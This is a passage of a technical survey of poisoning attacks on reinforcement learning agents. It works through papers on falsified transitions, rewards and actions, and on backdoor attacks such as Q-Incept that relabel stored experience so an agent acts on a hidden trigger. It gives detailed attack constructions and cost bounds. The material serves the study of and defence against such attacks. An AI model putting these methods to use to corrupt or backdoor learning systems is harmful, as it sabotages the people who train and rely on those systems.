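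The learning rate determines how long the damage lasts after the attacker leaves. With a rate of 1/k, after 10,000 poisoned tries, the learner needs more than 3,333 unpoisoned ones before the average rises back above 0.5. If it tries the risky action on only 5% of its visits, that takes about 67,000 visits. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, three unpoisoned tries are enough on average. If training ends before the attacker leaves, the learner keeps the wrong value.

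### Finding the cheapest false environment

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, treat transition poisoning as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities P but not the learner's algorithm. It looks for false probabilities P̂ that

minimise cost(P̂, P)

subject to ρ(target policy) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π,

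and P̂(s′|s,a) ≥ δ P(s′|s,a) for every transition.

Here ρ is the average reward per step that a policy earns in the false environment, and ε is the margin by which the target policy must outperform other policies. The constant δ, which is above 0 and at most 1, ensures that every previously possible transition remains possible.

To measure the cost, Rakhsha and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair. In the risky-action example, raising the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.3 also lowers the good one by 0.2, so the cost for that pair is 0.4. They then combine the pairs with

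(Σ c(s,a)^p)^(1/p)

where c(s,a) is the cost for one pair. With p = 1 this is the total change, and as p grows it approaches the largest change at any single pair. An attacker who worries that someone will notice one glaring alteration would choose a large p.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target policy against policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions in each, that means checking 100 policies instead of about 2^100. The problem is still harder than reward poisoning. False rewards don't change how often a policy visits each state, so the attacker can calculate those frequencies beforehand and the constraints are linear. False transitions do change the frequencies, so the constraints contain products of unknowns, and a standard solver may get stuck on a suboptimal solution.

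Transition poisoning may also have no solution, because it can only change the probabilities of outcomes that the environment already contains. If the risky action leads only to those two states, it can never be worth more than +1. If the safe action gave a reward of 1.2, no change in the probabilities would make the risky action better, though a false reward easily could. In the extreme case, every state-action pair has the same reward, so every policy has the same return and the attacker cannot make one better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the attack also fails when the rewards differ by no more than ε.

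They give a condition that guarantees the attack is possible, and prove it by constructing one. The attacker picks the state with the lowest value under the target policy and makes unwanted actions lead there more often, while target actions keep their true transitions. This works if the state's value is low enough to outweigh any immediate advantage of the unwanted action by a margin that grows with ε and with the time it takes to travel between the most distant states under the target policy.

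Their main experiment uses four states and the actions left and right. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the reward in the fourth varies between −5 and 5. An action moves the agent as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sends it to a random state. The target policy is to go right in every state. Reward poisoning was always possible, at a cost that rose with ε, but transition poisoning became impossible once ε exceeded 0.85. Transition poisoning also took longer to compute, at about 157 seconds for a version with 100 states, compared with 0.8 seconds for reward poisoning.

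The false environment that needs the smallest changes can still require a lot of interference over the course of live training. If it alters what follows a target action, the attacker has to keep interfering for as long as the learner follows the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore also study attacks that leave the outcomes of target actions unchanged. These generally need larger changes, but the attacker makes them only when the learner deviates from the target policy, which happens less and less often. In 20 runs against UCRL, an algorithm that explores by using optimistic estimates for what it hasn't yet tried, the learner came to follow the target policy and the attacker's average interference per step shrank towards zero. Without the restriction, total interference grew in proportion to time.

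In a longer version of the paper, Rakhsha and colleagues extend the framework from average reward, which UCRL maximises, to discounted reward, so that it also covers Q-learning. They also let the attacker combine false rewards with false transitions, with a separate penalty for each, and report that combining them lowers the total penalty.

### Attackers who know less

Attackers sometimes can't change an agent's rewards. A robot may calculate its reward from sensors inside its casing, for example, but an attacker can still wet the floor it drives on. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) give this limit as a reason to attack only through the environment.

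Their attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent. At regular intervals it observes the learner's current policy and adjusts a setting that controls how the environment responds to actions. Its goal is to make the learner take a chosen action in a chosen set of states, and behaviour in other states doesn't matter. Its penalty at each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate between the learner's actual behaviour in the altered environment and the target behaviour in the original one, which is zero if the two match. This rate splits into a part for the altered transitions and a part for the learner's deviation from the target policy, so the attacker can balance the size of its changes against how closely the learner follows the target.

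Both parts weight each state-action pair by how often the learner visits it. In the risky-action example, changing the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of about 0.15. If the learner takes the risky action on only 5% of its steps, the change adds less than 0.008 to the cost. Poisoning an action therefore adds little to the cost once the learner rarely takes it.

When the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm, it develops its strategy on a substitute learner and then uses it on the real one. If it can't see the learner's policy either, it builds the substitute from observed behaviour. Xu and colleagues report that their attack strategies transfer between learners.

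Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, remove a different assumption, namely that the attacker knows the transition probabilities. It only needs to know which next states each action can lead to. With probability δ(s,a), a separate dial for each pair (unrelated to Rakhsha and colleagues' δ), it replaces the next state in the learner's data with one drawn at random from that list, each being equally likely. The learner then sees

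P̂(s′|s,a) = (1 − δ(s,a)) P(s′|s,a) + δ(s,a)/n

where n is the number of possible next states.

Adjusting δ is easy but has a limited effect. For the risky action n = 2, so the probability of the bad outcome becomes 0.1 + 0.4δ. The attacker needs δ above 0.375 to reverse the choice, and even at δ = 1 the action's value falls no lower than 0. If an action can lead to only one state, changing δ has no effect.

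Li and colleagues therefore let the attacker falsify rewards as well. The attacker adjusts both transitions and rewards as data comes in, aiming for the smallest changes that give target actions Q-values at least ε above the alternatives. They tested the method on Q-learning in a small maze, where the attacker wanted the agent to leave the first square by going down, through penalty squares, instead of right. In five runs the agent learned to do so, with the intended gap of 1.0 between the two Q-values. But the attacker had also raised the reward for going down and penalised going right, so the test doesn't show what altered transitions could have done alone. The maze also supplied one transition for every state-action pair at every iteration, so the attack didn't depend on how the agent explored. They leave a proof of convergence to later work.

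### Swapping actions before they take effect

An attacker who swaps actions is more limited than one who can choose any next state, because the result must still come from one of the actions available in the current state. The learned value of an action is then a weighted average of the values of the actions carried out in its place.

In the risky-action example, this attacker can produce only a tie. When the learner picks "risky", the worst action the attacker can carry out instead is "safe", so both choices appear to pay 0.5. To make "safe" win, the attacker must also interfere when the learner picks "safe". Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, call the obvious way to do this an exchange attack. The attacker carries out "risky" whenever the learner picks "safe", and the reverse. The learner sees 0.8 for "safe" and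 soon picks it every time. The attacker then has to swap nearly every action forever, and the attack does the learner no harm because it still collects 0.8.

Adding a third action, "stop", which gives zero reward, lets the attacker leave "safe" alone and substitute "stop" whenever the learner picks anything else. Liu and Lai assume that at every state and every step, some action like this is worse than following the target policy. If the target policy is itself the worst available, the attacker may have to keep interfering at a constant rate.

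#### How LCB-H works

An attacker who doesn't know which action is worst can use LCB-H, named after the lower confidence bounds it calculates. In episodes of H steps, it does the following:

- If the learner picks the target action, the attacker lets it through.
- If the learner picks another action, the attacker carries out the target action instead with probability 1 − 1/H.
- With the remaining probability 1/H, it carries out whichever non-target action has the lowest confidence bound.

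With H = 10 and "stop" as the worst action, picking "risky" now yields 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 on average, slightly less than "safe". An attacker who knew all the values would carry out "stop" every time, widening the gap between "safe" and "risky" from 0.05 to 0.5.

LCB-H replaces most unwanted actions with target actions because it is also collecting data. To find the worst action, it has to estimate the total reward from taking each action and following the target policy afterwards, and it can only learn this from episodes in which target actions were carried out. The replacements produce such episodes even when the learner picks other actions. In a ten-step episode, the nine steps after the first all follow the target policy with probability at least 0.9⁹, or about 39%. LCB-H gives these episodes extra weight to make up for the ones it can't use. The weight never exceeds a factor of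 e, about 2.7, so a few unusual episodes can't dominate the estimate.

An action's lower confidence bound is its estimated value minus an error margin that shrinks as the attacker gathers more data on that action. The action with the lowest bound is therefore one that has a low estimated value or that the attacker has hardly tried.

#### What the guarantee covers

*Regret* is the reward a learner loses in total compared with always following the best policy. It is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step tends to zero. For an attacker who knows the environment, sublinear regret is all the proof needs. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between following the target policy and taking the worst action once. Suppose the attacker carries out that worst action with probability α whenever the learner strays, and the target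 action otherwise. Each stray choice then costs the learner at least αΔ. If its expected regret after T steps is at most R(T), the expected number of stray choices is at most

R(T) / (αΔ)

and the attacker never interferes more often than that. A learner that is good at finding the best policy is therefore also quick to adopt the attacker's.

LCB-H needs a stronger assumption because its estimate of the worst action can change between episodes, which changes the environment the learner faces. Liu and Lai's theorem requires sublinear *dynamic* regret, which is measured against the best policy for each episode. An ordinary regret guarantee doesn't imply this. Epsilon-greedy learning with a constant ε meets neither regret condition, because its random actions keep reducing its reward. If the substitution rule is fixed, the learner's Q-values still come to favour the target action, but the attacker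 has to keep replacing the learner's random actions.

The price of not knowing the environment is an extra term in the bound,

307 S A H⁴ log(2SAT/p) / Δ²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the bound fails with probability at most 4p. The term grows only with the logarithm of T, but it starts high. In Liu and Lai's simulation, S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and T is ten billion. Mean rewards range from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ can't exceed 0.6, and the term comes to more than 12 billion for any useful p. The theorem therefore permits the attack to fail on every step of the run.

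LCB-H did far better than that in a simulation with ten positions in a ring and five moves of up to two places either way, which sometimes missed. Against three learning algorithms, the numbers of stray choices and swaps both grew roughly with the logarithm of time. LCB-H nearly matched an attacker who knew the environment and used the same 1/H rule.

One of the three algorithms was UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus to the values of rarely tried actions. Because UCB-H assumes a fixed environment, Liu and Lai give it a separate proof. The number of swaps again grows with log T, so training ten times as long adds only a fixed number of swaps. But the main term contains H¹⁰, where H is the episode length, and this is already ten billion for a ten-step episode. The result is therefore good evidence of how the number of swaps grows with training, but nearly useless for estimating the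 number itself. All of these results apply to agents that store Q-values in a table, and Liu and Lai only conjecture that the idea carries over to neural networks.

### Recording an action the learner never took

TrojDRL, a backdoor attack on deep agents that Kiourti and colleagues published in 2019, rewards the agent for taking the target action when it sees a trigger, such as a small patch in the image. It also sometimes forces that action during training. SleeperNets (2024) scales the false reward to what the agent would otherwise have earned. Both attacks may need rewards far outside the normal range. In the Atari game Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacks produced values from −5 to +6. A simple range check catches such rewards, and clipping rewards during training removes much of their effect.

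Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an attacker can do while keeping every reward within bounds. Their example has two actions. "Quit" ends the episode with no reward, while "continue" leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, "continue" has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the attacker can reward the agent with at most 1 for quitting, the agent will still continue.

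Forcing the agent to quit during training doesn't change this, because the data correctly records "quit" and the attacker has only added visits. The three ways of interfering compare as follows:

| Attack | Learner picks | Environment receives | Data shows | Effect on Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced exploration | continue | quit | quit | none |
| Action poisoning | continue | quit | continue | "continue" falls |
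| Adversarial inception | continue | continue | quit | "quit" rises |

In an *adversarial inception* attack, the agent takes the action "continue", which has a value of 9, and the attacker then relabels the action as "quit" in the stored data. The attacker also adds the permitted bonus of 1, so the agent learns a value of 10 for "quit" and 9 for "continue". The attacker relabels actions only in states to which it has added the trigger, so the agent should quit when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy for the poisoned environment does both.

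Their practical version, Q-Incept, trains its own Q-network on the agent's clean experience to find out which actions went well. It adds the trigger to a small share of the stored steps, favouring those where the agent did unusually well or badly. If the action went well, it changes the recorded action to the target action and sets the reward to the highest seen so far. If an action other than the target went badly, it keeps the recorded action and sets the reward to the lowest. It also adjusts the preceding reward so that the change doesn't affect the values of normal states.

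The main experiments trained agents in seven environments with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. With rewards kept within bounds, Q-Incept made the agent take the target action 100% of the time in four Atari games and a simulated robot car, after poisoning 0.3% of training steps or fewer. In Q*bert, SleeperNets reached 56% and TrojDRL 23%. Q-Incept was less successful in a network-defence task (93% with 1% of steps poisoned) and a motorway-merging task (62% with 10%). The older attacks never exceeded 6% in the motorway-merging task. When Rathbun and colleagues removed the relabelling from the network-defence attack, its success fell below 5%.

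The target action also matters. In Breakout it was to do nothing, which often does the player no harm, and all three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. So a high success rate in that game is weak evidence that a method is effective.

Inception needs more access than steering. The attacker must read whole episodes and rewrite them before the agent learns from them, changing observations and rewards as well as actions. Inception is relevant to steering because it contrasts with forced exploration. Forcing a deep agent to take a bad action more often is a poor way to make that action look good.

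### Can an attack be impossible to undo?

A learner that knows an attacker's method may be able to undo the attack. For example, if the attacker always swaps left and right, the learner can swap them back. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes an attack that no learner can undo this way, even one that knows exactly how the attacker makes decisions.

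The proof assumes a finite list of possible environments whose probabilities the learner knows. One of them is the real environment, which stays fixed throughout. Before training starts, the attacker picks a training environment at random, with probabilities that may depend on the real one, and the learner trains only in that environment. The learner then commits to a policy and uses it in the real environment. Each possible environment has its own best policy, and any other policy does worse there by more than some amount ε from at least one starting state.

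Under these assumptions, the learner's expected regret is at least

ε × P_e

where P_e is the probability that the best possible guess about the real environment is wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then links P_e to what training reveals:

H(P_e) + P_e log N ≥ H(X) − I(X;Y)

N is the number of possible environments, and H(X) is the learner's initial uncertainty about the real one, X. The mutual information I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the training environment Y removes, and H(P_e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The attacker tries to make I(X;Y) as small as its budget allows. If I(X;Y) is zero and there are two equally likely environments, the inequality gives a lower bound of 23% on the learner's error rate, while the actual rate is 50%.

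The risky-action example makes a good test. Suppose the bad outcome has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.3, each equally likely to be the real one. The learner should take the risky action at 0.1 and the safe one at 0.3. This table gives its average loss if it trusts its training, and if it knows the attacker's method:

| What the attacker shows in training | Loss if trusting | Loss if informed |
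|---|---|---|
| Always the opposite environment | 0.20 | 0 |
| One of the two, by coin toss | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Always 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The informed learner completely reverses the first attack. Against the coin toss, it can only ignore its training and use the average, which makes the risky action worth 0.6. It is then wrong half the time and loses 0.1 each time it is wrong, exactly as the theorem predicts.

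The last row shows that the attack doesn't need randomness. An attacker who always shows the same environment, whichever one is real, also reveals nothing about which it is, and does more damage to a trusting learner. This may even have a lower attack cost. In the paper's planning example, the attack cost is 1.5 for disguising the first environment and 2 for disguising the second. Choosing which environment to show by coin toss has an average cost of 0.875, compared with 0.75 for always showing the second. The learner's regret in that example peaks at about 44% of the value it could have earned.

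Calling the attack "invincible" is therefore fair in a narrow sense, because no learner can extract information from training data that contains none. An informed learner can always fall back on what it knew before training, so the attack can at most make the training useless. The theorem also assumes that the learner learns nothing after training. In the risky-action example, 100 unaltered tries after deployment would identify the real environment with an error rate below 1%. The paper also gives an example with two deterministic environments in which no fixed policy is best from every starting state, but a learner that observed the result of a single move would know which environment it was in.

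In some situations, the learner has no chance to revise what it has learned. The paper imagines a country that sends drones to probe an opponent's air defences before one large attack, while the opponent tosses a coin to decide whether to switch its defences on for the probes. The assumption that learning stops is reasonable here, and so is the conclusion.

The simplest way to carry out the attack is to shuffle the names of the states throughout training, but this leaves the rewards unchanged. In the three-state test, all nine state-action pairs have different rewards, from 1.0 to 3.3. A learner that knows the reward table could use each reward to identify the true state and undo the shuffle. To prevent this, the attacker would have to disguise the rewards too.

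The tests on learning agents are small. One uses tabular Q-learning in a 12-state grid, and the other uses a deep Q-network to balance a pole on a cart. In the grid, the random attack changed how often the agent slipped, and on the cart it sometimes added a constant error to the agent's observations throughout training. In both tests, the random attack caused more regret than a deterministic one. But in the grid, the agent could reverse the deterministic attack, while under the random attack it used the misleading policy it had learned. This is like comparing the 0 for an informed learner with the 0.10 for a trusting one in the table above. If both learners trust their training, the deterministic swap does twice as much damage as the random one.

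## How many steps an attacker needs to install a policy

An attacker who chooses every reward can teach a Q-learner any policy, but the learner first has to reach the states where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many training steps an attacker needs to teach a policy at each of four levels of control over states and actions. The attacker also sets the rewards at every level, so the results don't show what steering can do alone.

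The paper is about a helpful teacher who wants a student to learn quickly, but its mathematics applies to any target policy. It therefore also covers an attacker who wants to teach a harmful one. The minimum number of steps needed to teach a policy is also the minimum an attacker needs to install it.

### Measuring an attack in steps

The learner keeps a Q-table and explores with an ε-greedy policy. In this paper, ε is the chance of picking any action other than the one with the highest Q-value, so with ε = 0.1 the learner picks another action on one step in ten. The attacker sees the whole table and knows the update rule. Training ends as soon as the target action has the highest Q-value in every state, even if the values are wrong.

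For a given environment, initial Q-table and target policy, the best attack takes some minimum expected number of steps. The *teaching dimension* is this minimum in the hardest case:

TDim = max over M, Q₀ and π† of ( min E[T] )

M is the environment, Q₀ the initial Q-table, π† the target policy and T the number of steps until the learner adopts it. The minimum is over everything the attacker could do, which depends on its level of control:

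- A level 1 attacker sets the state, the action and the next state, and can ignore the environment's rules.
- A level 2 attacker does the same, except that the learner picks its own actions.
- A level 3 attacker also leaves the actions to the learner, and can only choose start states and next states that the environment could have produced, however unlikely they are.
- A level 4 attacker controls nothing but the rewards.

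On the wet floor, a level 3 attacker could make the robot's wheels spin every time, although they normally spin one time in ten. The attacker couldn't move the robot directly from cell 3 to cell 1.

| Level | Teaching dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 10 steps |
| 2 | S(A−1) | 30 steps |
| 3 | order SAH (1/(1−ε))^D | order of 1,350 steps |
| 4 | order SAH (1/((1−ε) p_min))^D | order of 135 million steps |

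S, A and H are again the numbers of states, actions per state and steps per episode. The *diameter* D is the smallest number of moves that could take the learner from the start to the hardest state to reach, and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The example uses S = 10, A = 4, H = 20, D = 5, ε = 0.1 and p_min = 0.1. "Order" means the formula leaves out constant factors, so the last two figures are approximate.

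### Changing the learner's mind in one state

A level 1 attacker needs one visit to each state. It puts the learner in a state, makes it take the target action, and pays a reward large enough to move that action to the top of the ranking. For standard Q-learning, the reward is

r = (m + θ − (1−α) Q(s,a)) / α − γ max Q(s′,·)

where m is the highest Q-value among the other actions in s and θ is any positive margin.

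In the corridor with a correct Q-table, "left" in cell 3 is worth 7.29 and "right" is worth 9. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a single reward of 3.62 for stepping left raises "left" to 9.1, so the learner now prefers it to "right". Each update changes only one state's entries, and in the worst case every state needs a change, so an attack then takes at least S steps, one per state.

At level 2, the attacker has to wait for the learner to pick an action. If the target action is ranked last, a learner that never explores picks the action with the highest Q-value, and the attacker gives a reward low enough to move that action to last place. After A−1 such visits, where A is the number of actions, the target action is ranked first.

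Exploration could speed this up or slow it down. The learner might pick the target action by chance, and one large reward then completes the work. It might also pick an action that the attacker has already demoted, which wastes the visit. If n actions still rank above the target, the expected number of visits T(n) satisfies

T(n) = 1 + [1 − ε + (n−1)ε/(A−1)] T(n−1) + [(A−n−1)ε/(A−1)] T(n)

The first bracket is the chance of picking one of the n higher-ranked actions, and the second is the chance of a wasted visit. With the remaining probability, ε/(A−1), the learner picks the target action and needs no more visits. The solution is

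T(n) = n / (1 − ε(A−1−n)/(A−1))

In the worst case, n = A−1, the denominator is 1 and T(n) = A−1 for every ε, because the lucky and wasted visits cancel out. With four actions, this means three visits per state, or 30 steps for ten states.

### The peacock

A level 3 attacker can't place the learner where it wants, so it may spend most of its time getting the learner to the right state. Zhang and colleagues use an environment they call the "peacock" MDP to prove how long this can take. Its first D states form a long neck, which opens at the end into a tail of S−D−1 states. The remaining state is a dead end that the learner can't leave until the episode is over.

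At each state along the neck, one action can lead onwards and all the others lead to the dead end. Every action in the tail also leads to the dead end, so the learner can visit at most one tail state per episode.

In the example, the neck has five states and the tail has four. Suppose the target action is ranked last in each tail state, so the attacker needs three visits to each, or 12 trips down the neck. Even if the learner already prefers the correct action all along the neck, it completes the five moves without a random departure only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A successful trip therefore takes 1.69 episodes on average, or about 34 steps. Twelve trips take about 406 steps, and no level 3 attacker can do better in this environment.

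At level 4, each move along the route must also succeed by chance. If the probability of success is 0.1, the learner picks the correct action and moves on with probability 0.09, so it makes five such moves in a row in only about one episode in 169,000. Zhang and colleagues replace the tail with a branching tree in their formal proof for this level.

### NavTeach: teach the route, then the state

The peacock shows that some environments take this long. To show that none takes much longer, Zhang and colleagues designed an attack called NavTeach, short for "navigation-then-teach":

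1. Map every transition that the environment allows, and find a shortest route from the start to each state. Together, the routes form a tree in which no state is more than D moves from the start.
2. Work through the tree with the deepest branches first, so that each state comes after all the states beyond it.
3. For the current state, use rewards to teach the learner the route to it, one move at a time from the start.
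4. When the learner arrives, teach it the target action there, which takes at most A−1 visits on average.
5. Whenever the learner is off the route or in a finished state, pay a reward that leaves its Q-value unchanged.

The order matters because a target action can block the route to another state. Suppose the robot in the corridor prefers right everywhere and the attacker wants it to go left everywhere. If the attacker taught "left" in cell 3 first, then unless the robot explored, it would stop visiting cell 4 and would still prefer right there. NavTeach therefore starts with cell 4. It lets the robot go right from cell 3 to cell 4, then punishes it for going right in cell 4. Next it punishes "right" in cell 3, which opens the route to cell 2, and finally it punishes "right" in cell 2. Against a robot that never explores, on a dry floor, the attack takes six steps.

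Going through the deepest branches first also means that the learner never has to pass through a finished state to reach an unfinished one. The attacker doesn't have to undo any of its work, and it teaches each of the S−1 moves in the tree only once. With the S target actions, that makes 2S−1 things to teach, each of which takes at most A−1 successful trips. NavTeach therefore needs at most

(2S−1)(A−1) H (1/(1−ε))^D

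steps on average at level 3, or about 1,930 in the example. Together with the peacock, this puts the teaching dimension between roughly 400 and 1,930 steps. Replacing 1−ε by (1−ε)p_min gives the upper limit at level 4, about 193 million steps.

### What control of the next state is worth

Comparing the levels shows how much each kind of control reduces the number of steps an attacker needs. In the example, choosing the learner's actions cuts the number by a factor of three, and being able to put the learner in any state, even one it could not reach in a single move, cuts it by a factor of about 45. Choosing which of the possible next states occurs helps by far the most, cutting the number by a factor of 1/p_min for every move along the route, or 100,000 for five moves.

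This last figure depends on how unlikely the moves are. If each move on the route succeeds with probability 0.9, the level 4 attacker needs only about 1.7 times as many steps as the level 3 attacker. On a dry floor, where every action has only one possible result, choosing among possible next states gives the attacker no advantage.

Random exploration makes steering harder for a similar reason. Once a level 3 attacker has taught the route, only the learner's random actions can take it off course. The formula for the example gives 800 steps with no exploration, about 1,350 for ε = 0.1 and 25,600 for ε = 0.5. The effect grows with distance. Over a route of 20 moves, ε = 0.5 multiplies the number of steps by about a million. Exploration is therefore a possible defence, but it may help less in environments where a wrong move is easier to undo than in the peacock. In the corridor, for example,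 the robot can turn round, so a random action might delay the attacker by only a step or two.

If every state is reasonably easy to reach, an attacker needs on the order of SAH steps to teach the target policy. Zhang and colleagues compare this with UCB-B, a form of Q-learning with efficient exploration, which learns a good policy on its own in about H³SA/δ² steps, where δ is the acceptable loss of reward. With δ = 1 and 20-step episodes, UCB-B needs about 400 times as many steps as the attacker. The comparison is rough because UCB-B can ignore states that hardly affect its reward, while the attacker has to teach the target action in every state.

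### Assumptions behind the step counts

These figures are for the worst case, and many attacks would take fewer steps. Finding the fastest attack on a particular environment is NP-hard at level 3, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Zhang and colleagues show this by turning a version of the travelling salesman problem into an attack in which the learner needs exactly one useful visit to every state. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, had already found that perfect teaching is often intractable when the environment limits which examples the teacher can show. Attackers can still use NavTeach, which works without finding the fastest attack.

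The assumption that the attacker can give arbitrarily large rewards is more serious. In the corridor, a single reward of 3.62 reversed the robot's preference in cell 3 with α = 0.5. With α = 0.01, it would take a reward of 181, though the largest real reward in the environment is 10. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that two Q-learners take equally long to teach if their initial tables rank the actions in the same order. The learning rate has no effect on the number of steps only because the attacker can always give a larger reward. Zhang and colleagues leave rewards capped to a range, such as 0 to 1, to future work.

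The attacker also decides when training stops. If training continued in the corridor example with α = 0.5, one step left with the true reward would lower the value of "left" from 9.1 to about 8.2, and the robot would go right again. NavTeach also needs access to the Q-table at every step, which few outsiders would have. A more realistic attacker might have to rely on a record of the learner's past states, actions and rewards, like the "adaptive" attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which targets agents that adapt while in use.

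The results extend to SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, such as PPO. An attacker with no control over rewards, such as one using LCB-H to swap actions, can't rely on any of these step counts.

### How large the false rewards must be

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, asked how far an attacker must shift the rewards to make a target policy possible. They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their attacker changes only the costs and always makes the same change for the same state-action pair, so Q-learning converges to the correct Q-values for the false costs.

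If no reward changes by more than Δ, no entry in the final table changes by more than Δ/(1−γ). This gives a region around the true rewards in which the attack must fail. Its radius is

(1−γ) × d

where d is the smallest change in the Q-table that would make the target policy look best, measured by the entry that changes most.

Suppose the attacker wants the robot in the corridor to go left everywhere. Cell 2 is the hardest to change, because "right" is worth 8.1 there and "left" only 2. The attacker has to close this gap of 6.1, so one of the two values must change by at least 3.05. With γ = 0.9, an attacker who can't change any reward by more than 0.305 will certainly fail.

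Leaving this region doesn't guarantee success. Huang and Zhu also show that the attack succeeds exactly when, under the false rewards, following the target policy from the start is better than taking any other action once and then following it. If the attacker raises every reward for going left by Δ and lowers every reward for going right by Δ, then in cell 4 "left" is worth 1.62 + 2.71Δ and "right" is worth 10 − Δ. The attack works once Δ exceeds about 2.26, more than seven times the limit below which it must fail. Because the condition is linear in the rewards, an attacker who knows the environment can find the smallest sufficient change with standard software.

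#### Falsifying rewards in only some states

If an attacker can falsify rewards in only part of the environment, it matters which part. In the corridor, falsifying rewards in cell 2 alone is enough, because a reward of more than 12.35 for stepping left there makes "left" the best action everywhere. Falsifying rewards in cell 4 alone is also enough if the attacker cuts the reward for reaching cell 5 from 10 to below 1.62.

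Fixed false rewards in cell 3 alone cannot work. The robot will turn back in cell 4 only if being in cell 3 is worth more than 11.1. But then a robot in cell 2 would go right to cell 3 instead of going left for a reward of 2.

Huang and Zhu derive a test of whether control over certain states is enough to install a policy, whatever the true rewards are. The test uses only the transition probabilities and γ. Cell 2 passes, but cell 4 fails because the attack from there works only if the true rewards already give the robot a reason to go left in cell 2 once the big reward has gone. In a later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they show that false rewards in temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy, cause an error of at most a constant times their size.

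### Changing the rewards as the learner learns

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change its false rewards over time. A *non-adaptive* attack depends only on the state, the action and the next state, while an *adaptive* one can also depend on the learner's current Q-table. The attacker can't change the transitions, but it can steer the learner toward particular states by rewarding actions that lead there.

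Even an adaptive attacker needs false rewards above a minimum size. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that every entry in the table ends up within Δ/(1−γ) of its correct value whatever the attacker does, as long as the learner keeps trying every pair and its learning rates shrink suitably. For the corridor, their limit is again 0.305, and if Δ is below 0.0855, the learner ends up with the correct policy. They also prove that a non-adaptive attack succeeds if Δ exceeds (1+γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker must reverse. That threshold is about 5.8 in the corridor, where the attack already works at 2.26, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

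Larger gaps between good and bad actions raise all these limits, so Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards to widen the gaps. This helps only if the attacker's cap on false rewards doesn't rise with the real rewards.

The main advantage of adaptive attacks is speed. Under a non-adaptive attack, the learner may have to find remote states by exploring, and the time epsilon-greedy exploration takes to try every action in every state can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker can reward the learner for moving to a remote state, teach it the target action there, and then change the rewards to send it somewhere else. The Fast Adaptive Attack does this for one target state at a time, starting with the most distant.

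Zhang, Ma and colleagues tried adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on a five-state chain with a goal at one end. They counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the learner's policy differed from the target. Over 1,000 runs, the count averaged 9,430 for a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 and 30.4 for the Fast Adaptive Attack with Δ = 1. Part of this difference comes from the larger false rewards. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. A fairer test used Δ = 2 for every attack, on chains of three to 12 states. The number of steps grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain for the best non-adaptive attack they found, and in proportion to the length for the adaptive attacks.

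The proof covers only attackers who want to change a few states. With k target states, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor

(A/ε)^k

which is 20^k for two actions and ε = 0.1. It probably reflects cases in which a target action that the learner has already adopted blocks the route to the next target state, so that only a random action can get it past. More exploration makes this factor smaller. Exploration can therefore help an attacker whose earlier work is in the way, although it hinders one who already has a clear route.

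An attack can also be learned. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained a deep reinforcement learning algorithm to choose the false rewards, but on its own it never installed all the target actions. It did much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned to adjust it. In one task on a 10 × 10 grid, this cut the attack from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

### Letting the learner's exploration do the work

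Good learners soon stop trying actions that look bad, and an attacker can exploit this without knowing the learning algorithm. The attacks in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* falsify rewards only for actions that the attacker wants the learner to avoid. They therefore interfere less and less often, as do the attacks by Rakhsha and colleagues that leave target actions alone.

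One of the attacks generates a random policy and penalises every action that departs from it, so that the random policy looks best. Another trains a good policy in advance and penalises the learner for acting like it. In most tests on deep Q-networks, PPO and other algorithms, these attacks substantially worsened the learned policy while corrupting a small fraction of the training steps. However, they are designed only to make the learner perform poorly, which is easier than making it learn a particular policy.

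The drawback, again, is that each change has to be larger. To make the robot in the corridor go left everywhere just by penalising "right", the attacker needs a penalty of more than 8.38, compared with changes of 2.26 if it can also reward "left".

### When no affordable attack exists

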